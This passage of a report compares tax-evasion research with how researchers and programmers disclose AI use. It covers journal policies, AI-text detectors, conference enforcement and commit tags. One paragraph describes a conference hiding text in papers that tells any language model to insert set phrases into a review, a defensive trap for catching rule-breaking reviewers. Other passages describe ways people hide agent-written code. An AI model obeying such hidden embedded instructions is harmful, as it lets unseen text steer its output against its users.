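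In both countries, the third party had something to gain from reporting. A company that supplies a coding agent has no such motive to tell a journal what an author did with it, and may well lose customers if it does. Even if the supplier keeps logs, it is therefore like a shopper in São Paulo before the lottery, who knew about the sale but didn't report it to the authorities.

Since 2011, the United States has required companies that process card payments to tell the IRS how much each business received by card. Joel Slemrod and colleagues (2017), in *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?*, found that the businesses most likely to be affected raised their reported receipts by up to 24%. But they also reported higher expenses, which nobody else reported to the IRS, and these offset most of the increase in their taxable income.

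### Ecuador and the offsetting misreport

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies how firms in Ecuador responded when the tax office began using third-party data on them on a large scale in 2011 and 2012. The office had collected such data for several years but hardly used it. It worked out each firm's sales from its customers' purchase records, and added data on card payments, customs and bank interest. On 24% of corporate tax returns, the firm had declared less revenue than these sources showed.

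The tax office emailed almost 8,000 firms about old returns and asked for corrected ones within ten business days. Only 10–20% complied. Some emails never reached the right person, but most firms did nothing, and legal constraints made it hard for the office to prosecute them. In these cases, a third-party report exposed a false return and the firm suffered no consequence. A journal that discovered undisclosed AI use but had no procedure for dealing with it could easily end up in the same position as the tax office.

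The firms that did respond told the tax office roughly what it already knew. The first round of emails said only that a firm's declared revenue was too low, and firms that amended their returns declared an extra 36 cents for each missing dollar. Later emails stated the amount, and amending firms declared an extra 93 cents. More than a third of these firms matched the tax office's figure exactly, even though that figure was incomplete and true revenue was often higher.

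An AI declaration that a coding tool drafts from its log could have the same weakness. Authors might treat the draft as all they have to disclose and leave out a chatbot they used in another window.

The extra revenue produced hardly any extra tax, because firms raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. Suppose a firm had declared $190,500 in revenue and the tax office's data showed $255,300. At the average rates, it would add about $60,300 in revenue and $57,900 in costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only $2,400.

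An offsetting misreport is a false entry on an unchecked line that cancels out a forced correction on a checked one. Honest correction is a poor explanation for the costs that firms added in Ecuador. Over half the emails concerned gaps of more than $50,000, and 28% of the firms had originally reported no revenue at all. The category of cost that firms raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is very hard to verify. Some of the added costs may still have been real. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a firm hiding its sales might also hide genuine expenses, to look small and report a believable profit margin. A tax office could separate real expenses from false ones only with expensive audits.

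If a journal received logs from the suppliers of coding agents, an author could no longer deny that an agent wrote her evaluation script, but she could add that she had "carefully reviewed every line". The logs could not disprove this, and the referee might think as highly of the paper as if she had denied using the agent. Similarly, a regulator could obtain a count of AI-written code from a lab, but the lab could then overstate how closely people supervised the agents. Checking one line of a disclosure is still worthwhile, as Brazil's extra revenue shows, but some misreporting will probably move to the lines that are not checked.

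### What auditors cannot find

Audits count only the misreporting that auditors detect, so the Danish rates are lower bounds. They probably understate evasion most for self-reported income, because cash payments without receipts leave auditors little evidence. The true gap in evasion rates between self-reported and third-party-reported income may therefore be wider than the measured one.

The statistical corrections that the IRS uses are also uncertain. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had to simulate undetected fraud and the shadow economy to estimate how much the country loses. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) puts the loss at $116 billion to $304 billion a year, a wide range that reflects how little anyone knows about evasion that leaves no record.

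Random audits are particularly poor at measuring evasion by the very rich. The IRS warns that its samples include few people with reported incomes of $5 million or more. If a few of them hide huge sums and the rest hide little, a small sample can easily miss those few. The agency's estimates also do not fully cover foreign income, digital assets or profits that pass through partnerships to their owners. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tax Gap* notes that the IRS has little information on how evasion varies with income, though research suggests that high earners probably evade the most relative to their income.

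The AI industry is similarly concentrated. A few labs do most of the work that outsiders worry about, and they have the most complicated records and the best lawyers. Sampling papers at random would reveal a lot about ordinary researchers but almost nothing about those labs, so a regulator would have to examine each lab individually.

Inspectors can also overstate what a taxpayer owes. The IRS assumes they never do, although large corporations and wealthy people sometimes win a reduction on appeal. And inspectors may find less than they could if the firm they inspect also pays them, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed.

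Audits of tax returns miss people who don't file. The IRS estimates the resulting lost tax separately, at $63 billion for 2022, largely from third-party reports about people who filed late or not at all. Similarly, if a lab publishes nothing about its use of AI, there is no statement to audit, and only outside records could reveal that use.

Undeclared income tends to show up eventually as a bank deposit or a new house, which an inspector can ask about. But an author who takes an idea from a chatbot and writes it up in her own words may leave no trace outside the chat.

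## Do researchers disclose AI use in papers when they must?

Academic publishing is the largest trial so far of self-reported AI use. Most leading journals now require researchers to disclose whether they used AI, but editors usually have nothing to check the answers against.

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the author guidelines of 5,114 journals in the most-cited quarter of their fields. By January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on AI writing tools. Nearly all of these policies allowed the tools if authors declared using them, and only 27 journals banned them outright. By October, almost 800 more journals had adopted a disclosure rule.

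He and Bu then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but He and Bu estimate that only one in 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use disclosed it that quarter.

The 40 to 1 ratio of estimated to disclosed AI use would imply a misreporting rate of about 97%, compared with the 37% that Danish tax inspectors found for income that no third party reported. But the ratio compares a statistical estimate of AI use with a word search for disclosures, and both methods have weaknesses.

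### Estimating AI text in a group of papers

Chatbots use certain words more often than people do. Suppose the adjective "intricate" appears in 1% of abstracts written by people and 9% of abstracts written by a chatbot. If it appears in 2% of this month's abstracts, the most likely explanation is that a chatbot wrote one in eight of them. He and Bu did this with all the adjectives at once, looking for the mix of human and AI writing that made the observed word counts most probable. This method estimates AI use across a group of papers, but it cannot identify which authors should have disclosed it.

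He and Bu checked the estimate in three other ways. They counted 110 words typical of chatbots, measured how far the use of certain style words had risen above its 2021–2022 trend, and ran a small sample of abstracts through ZeroGPT, an online AI-text detector. The two word-based checks followed the main estimate closely, and the detector followed it more loosely. The agreement among the word-based methods is only moderately reassuring, because the same things can mislead all of them. He and Bu acknowledge that formulaic technical prose and the habits of non-native English speakers may look like AI text. They also cannot tell whether a chatbot polished an abstract or composed it, which matters because many journals exempt polishing from disclosure.

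He and Bu probably undercounted disclosures. They looked for statements about writing help in the methods and acknowledgements, but many journals ask for a separate declaration just before the references. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched everything except the reference list and found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025. Most were in articles published by Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. The true gap across science may therefore be well below 40 to 1, though still very large.

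AI text spread just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. This does not mean that authors disobeyed, because a journal that asks for disclosure permits AI use, though He and Bu's title presents the result as a failure. The 76 disclosures are more relevant. About two-thirds of them appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly the share of journals that have one. If the policies had worked, those journals would probably have had a larger share of the disclosures. However, the numbers are small, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers. He and Bu suggest that policies may be leading some authors to disclose, but as *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out, their analysis does not establish this.

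### How often detectors are wrong

A detector that judges papers one at a time can point to individual authors, so its errors matter more. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) ran 7,251 articles from the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* through Originality.AI, a commercial detector, which estimated whether AI had written more than a tenth of each article. It flagged none of the articles from January 2022 and 11.3% of those from March 2025. Of the 195 articles flagged in total, only six (3.1%) disclosed AI help with the writing.

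Before chatbots were common, the detector already flagged up to 2.2% of a month's articles. Most of these were presumably false alarms, although older translation and grammar software could explain a few. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written articles, about 70 of the 195 flagged articles were false alarms. The disclosure rate among the rest would then be about 5% instead of 3.1%, so false alarms do not explain why so few authors disclosed. They would still be a serious matter for those 70 groups of authors if the journal acted on the detector's results.

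The detector also misses AI text. It flagged only six of the fifteen articles that disclosed AI writing help, though the other nine may have contained too little AI text to count. If it catches only 40% of AI-assisted articles, then about a quarter of the articles from March 2025 had AI help, rather than the 11.3% it flagged. But fifteen articles are too few to support this correction, and Wolfrath and colleagues did not attempt one.

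Detectors are of little use for finding AI assistance with anything except prose. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, studied 24 series of economics working papers, which circulate before journal publication. A detector flagged about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use, and about one in eight of the papers it flagged had a disclosure. That is not much more overlap than chance would produce. About four in five disclosures mentioned work such as coding, data preparation or analysis, which leaves no trace in the wording of an introduction. A detector would also miss AI help with the evaluation script from the start of this report if the researcher wrote her memo herself.

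A detector's settings can change the result as much as the papers do. The chairs of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a machine-learning conference, used a detector called Pangram, which splits a paper into passages and reports the percentage it classifies as AI-written. With passages of 250–350 words, 42.7% of the submissions scored 90% or more, compared with 12.7% when the passages were about 100 words. With shorter passages, a few AI-written sentences are less likely to get a whole page classified as AI-written, but the detector also misses more AI text. When the chairs tested ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, all ten scored at least 90% with the longer passages, but only seven did with the shorter ones.

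The chairs ran Pangram on 159 pre-ChatGPT papers from a 2022 conference, and none had half or more of its text flagged. That is better than Originality.AI's record on medical articles, but a detector with a true error rate of nearly 2% could still make no mistakes on 159 papers.

### How the rates can run from 0.1% to 64%

Studies of other journals and conferences found much more disclosure than He and Bu did. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) counted declarations in 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 journals of the BMJ Group, a British medical publisher that began requiring disclosure in April 2024. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) did the same for 82,829 manuscripts sent to 13 American medical journals that asked every author whether they had used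 AI.

The highest disclosure rates come from computer science. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) examines every submission to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and the accepted papers at EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI-use sections of 160 randomly drawn submissions to ICLR 2027.

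| Papers | Where authors disclosed | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles since 2023 (He and Bu) | Methods or acknowledgements, writing help only | 0.1% |
| *JAMA Network Open* articles, 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | Acknowledgements, writing help only | 0.2% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, September 2023 to May 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | Answer to a question at submission | 2.7% |
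| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, April to November 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | Compulsory disclosure at submission | 5.7% |
| Economics working papers, July to October 2026 (Fourie) | Voluntary statement in the paper | About 20% |
| EMNLP 2025 accepted papers (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Paper or submission checklist | 40% |
| ICLR 2026 submissions (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | Usually a separate section of the paper | 64% |
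| Sample of ICLR 2027 submissions (Leysen and colleagues) | Compulsory section of the paper | Practically all |

These rates can all be right. They differ partly because disclosure has become more common over time. Declarations to the JAMA Network journals rose from 1.6% to 4.2% in less than two years, and in economics they rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about one paper in five. Rates also differ by field. Machine-learning researchers probably use AI more than doctors do, and they have less reason to be embarrassed about it.

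The disclosure rate also depends on whether one counts declarations to editors or acknowledgements in published articles. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*, but Wolfrath and colleagues found an acknowledgement of AI writing help in only 0.2% of the journal's published articles. Wolfrath's study period began long before the journal asked authors about AI use, and the study excluded help with code. Authors may also have declared AI use more often in manuscripts that were rejected than in those that were accepted. Even so, readers probably learn about only a fraction of the AI use that authors report to editors.

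Some researchers may not disclose AI use even when a journal requires it. The BMJ journals required every author to disclose AI use, and 5.7% reported any, although surveys put the share of researchers who use AI at 50–76%. Comparing these figures overstates underreporting, because the surveys asked about people's research in general rather than a single paper. A biologist who used a chatbot for one paper out of five would count as an AI user in a survey but could truthfully declare no use on the other four. AlFayyad and colleagues conclude only that authors "may be underreporting".

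ICLR is a better comparison because it changed its rule while its field stayed the same. In 2026 it required authors to disclose any use of language models but only encouraged them to do so in a separate section. For 2027 it made the section compulsory. Of the 160 submissions for that year that Leysen and colleagues read, 159 described AI help with the work, and the other mentioned AI only as part of its method. None claimed to have used no AI. Researchers were also using AI more by then, so the new rule does not explain the whole increase. But the rise in disclosure from 64% to nearly all submissions in one year suggests that many authors who had not disclosed AI use were willing to do so once every paper had to include the section.

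### What authors admit to

A paper can disclose some uses of AI and still omit the ones that matter most. Among the ICLR 2026 statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, 16.1% mentioned code and 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose various uses, on a scale from 1 to 5. Synthetic data averaged 4.02, new hypotheses 3.54 and code 2.96, while polishing the text, the kind of use disclosed most often, was near the bottom.

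This pattern could be innocent, since editing is a very common use of AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi had no record of what the authors had done, so they could not tell whether a use was rare or just rarely disclosed. The tax model predicts the same pattern, but because people disclose the uses that are least damaging to admit.

The statements for ICLR 2027 are quite different from those for 2026. Leysen and colleagues sorted them by the largest role that authors reported for AI. In 61 of the 159 papers, AI had helped only with writing and similar tasks. In 37 it had also helped with code, and in another 37 it had contributed to ideas, analysis or interpretation. In the remaining 24, AI had done some of the research largely on its own. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now lists tasks for which authors must disclose AI use, including refining hypotheses, designing experiments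 and interpreting results. Coding agents improved a lot between the two conferences, which surely explains part of the change. I would be surprised if that explained all of it, given how rarely the 2026 authors mentioned anything except editing.

The new statements are still hard to interpret because most authors wrote that AI "assisted" them, which could describe almost any share of the work. Leysen and colleagues point out that a co-author who ran nearly all the experiments can also truthfully be said to have helped run them. They classified each vague statement at the lowest level of AI use it could mean, so their count of 24 papers in which AI worked mostly by itself is a minimum.

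Some authors evidently gave their disclosure no thought. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR 2026 submissions. In it, the authors thanked language models for polishing the text and denied that the models had any part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Shared authorship doesn't explain the repetition, and Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated. Many authors probably asked a chatbot for a disclosure statement and pasted in the answer. The denial may be true of all 95 papers, but readers can't learn anything about a particular paper from it.

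### What disclosure costs an author

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged professors, analysts, managers, artists and investment funds, among others. Participants placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Wording the disclosure more softly didn't prevent the loss of trust. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result.

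Schilke and Reimann also found that people are trusted less when someone else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. Disclosing is therefore in an author's interest if they expect to be caught, but staying quiet is the better choice if they expect nobody to check, as the tax model implies.

A 2026 experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, described by Leysen and colleagues and by Mohapatra and Pruthi, had a more encouraging result. Machine-learning experts rated abstracts written by people, written by a language model, or written by people and edited by a model. Experts who knew the origin of each abstract rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess. The edited abstracts were rated highest for clarity, and the fully AI-written ones were rated lowest for quality and trust.

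One way to reconcile the two results is that machine-learning experts no longer fully trust an abstract that doesn't mention AI. If they suspect AI everywhere, disclosing that it only edited the text would reassure them. Schilke and Reimann's experiments count somewhat against this, since they found a penalty whether or not people already knew that AI was involved. The results may instead differ because machine-learning experts use these tools every day, and because an abstract is a small thing to judge compared with a professor or an investment fund.

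Neither experiment measured rejection, which is probably what authors fear most. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that tests whether an AI-use statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper. They instead tested AI reviewers, which some conferences now use alongside people. They took 150 ICLR submissions, changed only the AI-use statement, and had six AI systems review the versions.

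None of the six AI reviewers rated papers significantly lower for disclosing AI help with writing, code or research than for stating that no AI was used. Three gave lower ratings when the disclosure said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text. All six gave lower ratings, on average, when AI had supposedly done everything. Leysen and colleagues then simulated a conference where a single AI reviewer decided which papers to accept, and changed one accepted paper at a time to disclose the use of an agent. Where the penalty was significant, the share of these papers that were rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than the share a second review would have rejected by chance.

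Real conferences don't let one AI system decide, and most of the tests used only one wording for each level of AI use. Still, the result suggests that authors have an incentive to understate an agent's work. Admitting to some AI help doesn't appear to hurt a paper's chances with these reviewers, but describing an agent's work in full can get the paper rejected. An author could avoid the penalty by calling the agent an assistant, and many of the real ICLR statements are worded that way.

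*The Disclosure Tax*, an essay on the website of Washington University in St. Louis, describes why mathematicians may not disclose AI use. Disclosure earns a paper no credit, and a sceptical referee may hold it against the authors. If everyone disclosed, it would be as unremarkable as citing a software package, so each author has reason to let others go first. A compulsory section avoids this problem because nobody has to go first. It does less for authors who used AI much more than others did.

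### Forgetting, misunderstanding and hiding

Some missing disclosures are mistakes rather than evasion, and others break no rule. *When disclosure rules are not enough* reports that more than 90% of the 5,229 academics in a survey by the journal *Nature* considered it acceptable to use AI for editing and translation in at least some circumstances. Many journals do not ask authors to declare basic copy-editing, but ICLR in 2026 asked them to declare any use of AI, so the same grammar check could need a declaration at ICLR but not at one of those journals.

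Even within one journal, authors may not know whether they must disclose their AI use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, observes that many journals require disclosure if AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript but not if it checks grammar and spelling. A chatbot asked to fix the grammar will often rewrite the sentence, so both descriptions fit. Matsubara adds that authors may worry about being marked down for using AI and, if their English is poor, for not using it. Journal editors also report confusion. One editor quoted in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* had never seen a disclosure in the methods section, although the journal suggested putting it there.

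Researchers can also make honest errors in disclosure because they misremember how they used AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and thought up ideas alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether they or the AI had produced a sentence or idea, and those who had mixed the two made the most errors. A research paper usually takes months, and authors tend to write the declaration at the end, so they may have to recall work from much more than a week earlier.

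Researchers seem to disclose AI use more fully when a form asks about each stage of the research. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had 31 authors write disclosure statements with and without such a form. The statements written with the form were longer and more complete, and the authors felt no less comfortable with them. Since the same people wrote both, they were willing to disclose at least some of what they left out without the form.

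Other authors know that they used AI and decide not to mention it. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers by Yusuf and colleagues, which suggests that people may stay silent because they have judged their own use appropriate or because using AI has become normal. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a Springer Nature survey in which authors left about half of their AI use undisclosed. Among doctoral students and other early-career researchers, the share was over three-quarters. Forgetting cannot explain this, because the respondents remembered the use and reported it in the survey. Some of it was probably copy-editing that they had no duty to declare. People who deliberately hid AI use in their papers may also have hidden it in the survey.

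I think most authors counted as not disclosing in the early figures weren't trying to deceive anyone. They saw their AI use as minor, the rules were vague, and often no form required an answer. ICLR authors quickly began to disclose once they had to fill in a section, which fits this explanation better than widespread lying. Evasion is more plausible where a venue asked a clear question and the author gave a false answer, or a true one that left out most of the AI use. Conferences have begun to look for such cases.

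### What happened when conferences checked

NeurIPS came closest to punishing undeclared AI use. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view, it required people to write the text and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Authors had to state how they had used AI and confirm that they had followed the rule. The chairs then ran all 969 submissions through Pangram, an AI-text detector. They rejected 178 papers without review and asked for evidence that people had written another 123.

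Most of these authors had papers rejected for containing too much AI text, whatever they had declared. The chairs rejected any paper that scored at least 90%, or at least 80% if there were other grounds for suspicion, such as an author with several solo submissions. But if the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing, a score of 50% was enough for rejection. Twenty-two papers fell under this rule. It rewarded disclosure, since an author whose paper scored 60% could avoid rejection by admitting to some AI use.

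The chairs' figures also show roughly how many authors denied any AI use. About 600 submissions scored at least 50%, and around 280 of those were dealt with under the higher thresholds. Of the remaining 320 or so, only 22 had denied or failed to declare AI use, so more than nine in ten must have declared some. Since all authors also had to confirm that AI had done no more than light editing, many of these declarations probably understated its role. The tax model predicts this kind of partial honesty, which a simple count of disclosures would not show.

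The fairness of the rejections depends on the detector's accuracy. To test the detector, Pangram, the chairs used AI in 12 ways on passages from ten older papers. Pangram flagged the passages that AI had clearly written. It flagged none that AI had only proofread or lightly edited, and none in which AI had supplied a fifth of the text or less. These results are reassuring, but the tests were small, and the 178 rejections normally could not be appealed.

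ICLR (2026) was more cautious. In November 2025 it warned that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use, but it promised to act only on concrete evidence because detectors make mistakes. That evidence was mostly references to publications that don't exist. Software flagged suspicious references, and at least three people checked each paper before the organisers rejected it. ICLR rejected 779 submissions that year for breaking rules of all kinds but did not publish a separate figure for undisclosed AI use.

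An invented reference is good evidence that nobody checked the AI's work, but weak evidence of whether the AI use was disclosed. An author who declared everything but overlooked one false reference would lose the paper, while one who had an agent run all the experiments and disclosed nothing would keep it if they checked the references carefully. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes a detector report by the company Pangram, which found that 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions had more than half AI text. Nobody has shown how many of those were among the 36% without a disclosure statement.

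The best-documented punishments of 2026 were for AI use in reviews, not papers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain how ICML, another large machine-learning conference, caught reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to. The organisers added text to each paper that human readers couldn't see, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by accident. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

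The trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work. Some of the reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility. ICML had offered a choice between a policy that banned AI and one that allowed some uses, and had put nobody under the ban who strongly preferred the other, so the reviewers could not blame a vague rule. The organisers declined to judge anyone's intentions. They also pointed out that the trap was easy to avoid and had been publicly known for most of the reviewing period, so it probably caught only the most careless reviewers.

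ICML could set this trap because it supplied the file that reviewers gave to the chatbot. A conference has no such access to an author's work before submission. NeurIPS therefore asked the 123 authors it doubted for a version history of their paper, including the text before the AI edits, just after them and in its final form. They had to show that AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs expect this kind of record to become standard. It would be harder to fake than a sentence in the acknowledgements, but authors would still keep it themselves and choose what to send.

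## Can records of AI-written code replace declarations?

Programmers already keep the kind of version history that NeurIPS requested from the authors it doubted. Most software projects store every change with its date, author and a short message, and many coding agents automatically add their own name to that message. If these records were complete, nobody would need to ask programmers whether they had used AI.

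### From the session log to a company's percentage

The evaluation script, with 450 lines from an agent and 50 from the researcher, shows how much detail the records lose. The fullest record is the agent's session log, which may be on the researcher's computer, where she can delete it, or with the agent's supplier. The log covers only that agent. If her editor's autocomplete finished 20 of her 50 lines and she pasted in ten more from a chat window, the log contains none of those 30.

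She then saves the script as a commit, a single recorded change to the project's code. Many agents can make the commit for her. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes how such an agent often writes the commit message and may add a line naming itself as co-author. Less commonly, the agent is listed as the author. The tag applies to the whole commit, so it would be the same if the agent had written five lines instead of 450. If she makes the commit by hand, there may be no tag.

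A researcher can switch off the tag that a coding tool adds to commits to show that AI helped write the code. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can replace its tag with any text, and that users and administrators of Cursor, a rival tool, can turn its tag off. The code editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting GitHub's Copilot in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise in tagged commits may therefore result from a company changing a setting rather than from greater use of AI.

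More information is lost when the commit joins the shared code. She usually proposes it in a pull request, a package of commits for others to review, and sometimes only the pull request carries the tag. Many projects squash the commits in a pull request into one, which puts her work and the agent's under a single message. A maintainer, the person who accepts changes to part of a project, can also delete the tag. Corbet (2026) wrote in the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* that at least one Linux kernel maintainer was doing this. People also edit what agents write. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged pull requests from Claude Code went through further changes, so a commit under an agent's name may contain much human code.

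Finally, the company calculates what percentage of its code AI wrote. It has to decide which code to include, whether to count lines or commits, and whom to credit for a line that an agent wrote and a person corrected. In the records it uses, some AI code is already credited to people and some human code to agents, and a reader who sees only the percentage can't correct for either error.

### What the tags miss

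Horikawa and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established open-source projects. Between June 2025 and August 2026, about 6% of commits carried a recognised sign of one of five agents. They advise researchers to treat such counts as a minimum.

The true amount of AI-written code is unknown, but other traces suggest that it is far above the recorded minimum. Programmers often keep a file of standing instructions for a coding agent in the project's repository, alongside its code and history. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) found 4,738 repositories with such files or similar ones, and 1,346 of them (28%) had no commit that named an AI as co-author. Some of those projects may never have used the tool, and *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, gives the same caveat about these files. The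 census also found that searching only for agents' own accounts would undercount Claude Code thirtyfold, because most of its work appears under the user's account.

A detector might recover the missing tags from the code and the commit message. Horikawa and colleagues removed the tags from their commits and trained several detectors to find the agents' work. With known agents' commits at their actual share of 6%, at most 33% of the commits a detector flagged came from a known agent. Some of the other 67% may be untagged AI work, so the detectors may be more accurate than this figure suggests, but there is no way to tell which commits those are. The detectors also relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with ten for a person's, and a programmer who wanted to hide an agent's work could write a shorter message.

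*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a classifier that scored 97.2% on a standard accuracy measure when identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request. This apparently contrary result is for a much easier task than deciding whether an agent was involved. The paper suggests that the method could also find agents' code in pull requests that people submit, but leaves testing this to future work.

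Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over a change submitted to an open-source media player, which added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The commits had no tag identifying an AI agent, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. The maintainer rejected the change as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The maintainer and these users may well have been right, but records could not settle the dispute, because the missing tag was equally consistent with both accounts.

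### The Linux kernel gives up its tag

Because the automatic tags are patchy, many projects also ask for a declaration. *We Permit the Use of AI, but ...* (2026) found that 48.8% of the open-source AI policies it examined required contributors to disclose AI use, 4.6% made disclosure optional, and the rest gave no explicit guidance.

The best-known attempt was in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. From January 2026, the kernel's guidance called for contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. Maintainers later shortened this to "Assisted-by: LLM", partly because the line gave AI companies free advertising. Chehab (2026), in the mailing-list thread *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, also quotes the kernel developer Theodore Ts'o, who pointed out that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were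 secret. People who follow AI research automation most want to know about these models.

About 10% of the changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle (1,884 out of 18,533) had the AI-disclosure tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). At a meeting of maintainers in October, one guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. As with the BMJ journals, the two figures don't give a misreporting rate, because one is a share of patches and the other a share of people. But hardly anyone at the meeting seems to have believed that the 10% reflected actual AI use. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash against people who used AI. Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it.

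The Linux kernel no longer requires contributors to tag their use of AI, according to *AI Coding Assistants* in the kernel documentation. Beale (2026), in *Security Fix Dynamics*, dates the removal of the requirement to 13 October and quotes the commit that made the change, which describes actual use as "far more widespread" than the tags indicated. Under the current rule in the kernel documentation, a person, not an AI agent, must add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. That person must also review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the result.

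Beale's counts give some idea of what the tag missed. Between July and September 2026, contributors declared AI help in 30% of fixes to kernel code more than six months old. This is higher than the 10% for all changes, probably because AI has become very good at finding old bugs. People who had never contributed before made 258 such fixes in the last quarter of 2025 and 3,149 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the later fixes, 2,073 had no AI declaration. Undeclared fixes by newcomers had therefore risen about eightfold, while those by established developers rose by 40%. It is hard to see what except AI would have enabled so many strangers to repair old kernel code within nine months, although in some cases another person's AI may have found the bug and the newcomer only fixed it. (Beale's own disclosure is unusually full. A footnote states that Claude wrote almost all of the paper's text and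 did all the data analysis.)

The tag was also too vague, which better compliance would not have fixed. Hildenbrand (2026), a maintainer writing in the July thread, said he couldn't tell how a contributor had used AI when the tag was present, or whether they had used it at all when the tag was missing. Another participant listed seven kinds of help, from having a model write the whole patch to reading an AI summary at the top of a Google search, and asked which of them needed the tag. They tagged only the patches that a model had written, because they thought a lower bar would cover nearly every patch.

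Nearly all ICLR authors disclosed once the section was compulsory, so the Linux case doesn't show that programmers won't disclose. In the kernel, a patch from an honest contributor who used no AI looked the same as one from a dishonest contributor who used a lot. Thomas Gleixner, a kernel developer, half-joked at the October meeting that Linux needed a "Not-assisted-by" tag. The tag would have helped, because a contributor hiding AI use would have had to write something false instead of leaving a line out.

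Other projects have rules closer to this. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes PicoClaw, where every pull request must state whether the code is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. The last category includes work done without AI, so even PicoClaw doesn't require contributors to state that they used none. Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promises no penalty for using AI but rejects pull requests if its maintainers suspect undisclosed use. This makes it safer to disclose AI use and riskier to hide it, in line with the tax model. However, maintainers may wrongly suspect a contributor who simply writes long commit messages. The Python project says only that it appreciates disclosure.

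It is still unclear whether the wording of a rule makes much difference. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) compared eight general scientific projects, all of which ask for disclosure, with 11 quantum-computing projects, three of which do. In the median general project, 4.56% of 2026 pull requests disclosed AI use, compared with 0.43% in the median quantum project. The two communities may use AI to different extents, so the request for disclosure may not explain the tenfold difference. Averages can also mislead. In one project, half of all commits disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

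### What 80% and 90% measure

Anthropic's figure of 80% excludes code that never reached its production codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company's leadership also estimates a share of more than 90%, which includes scripts and experimental code. People write much of that code for a single use, so they probably leave more of it to an agent. The evaluation script might count towards the 90% but not the 80%.

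| AI share | Of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|
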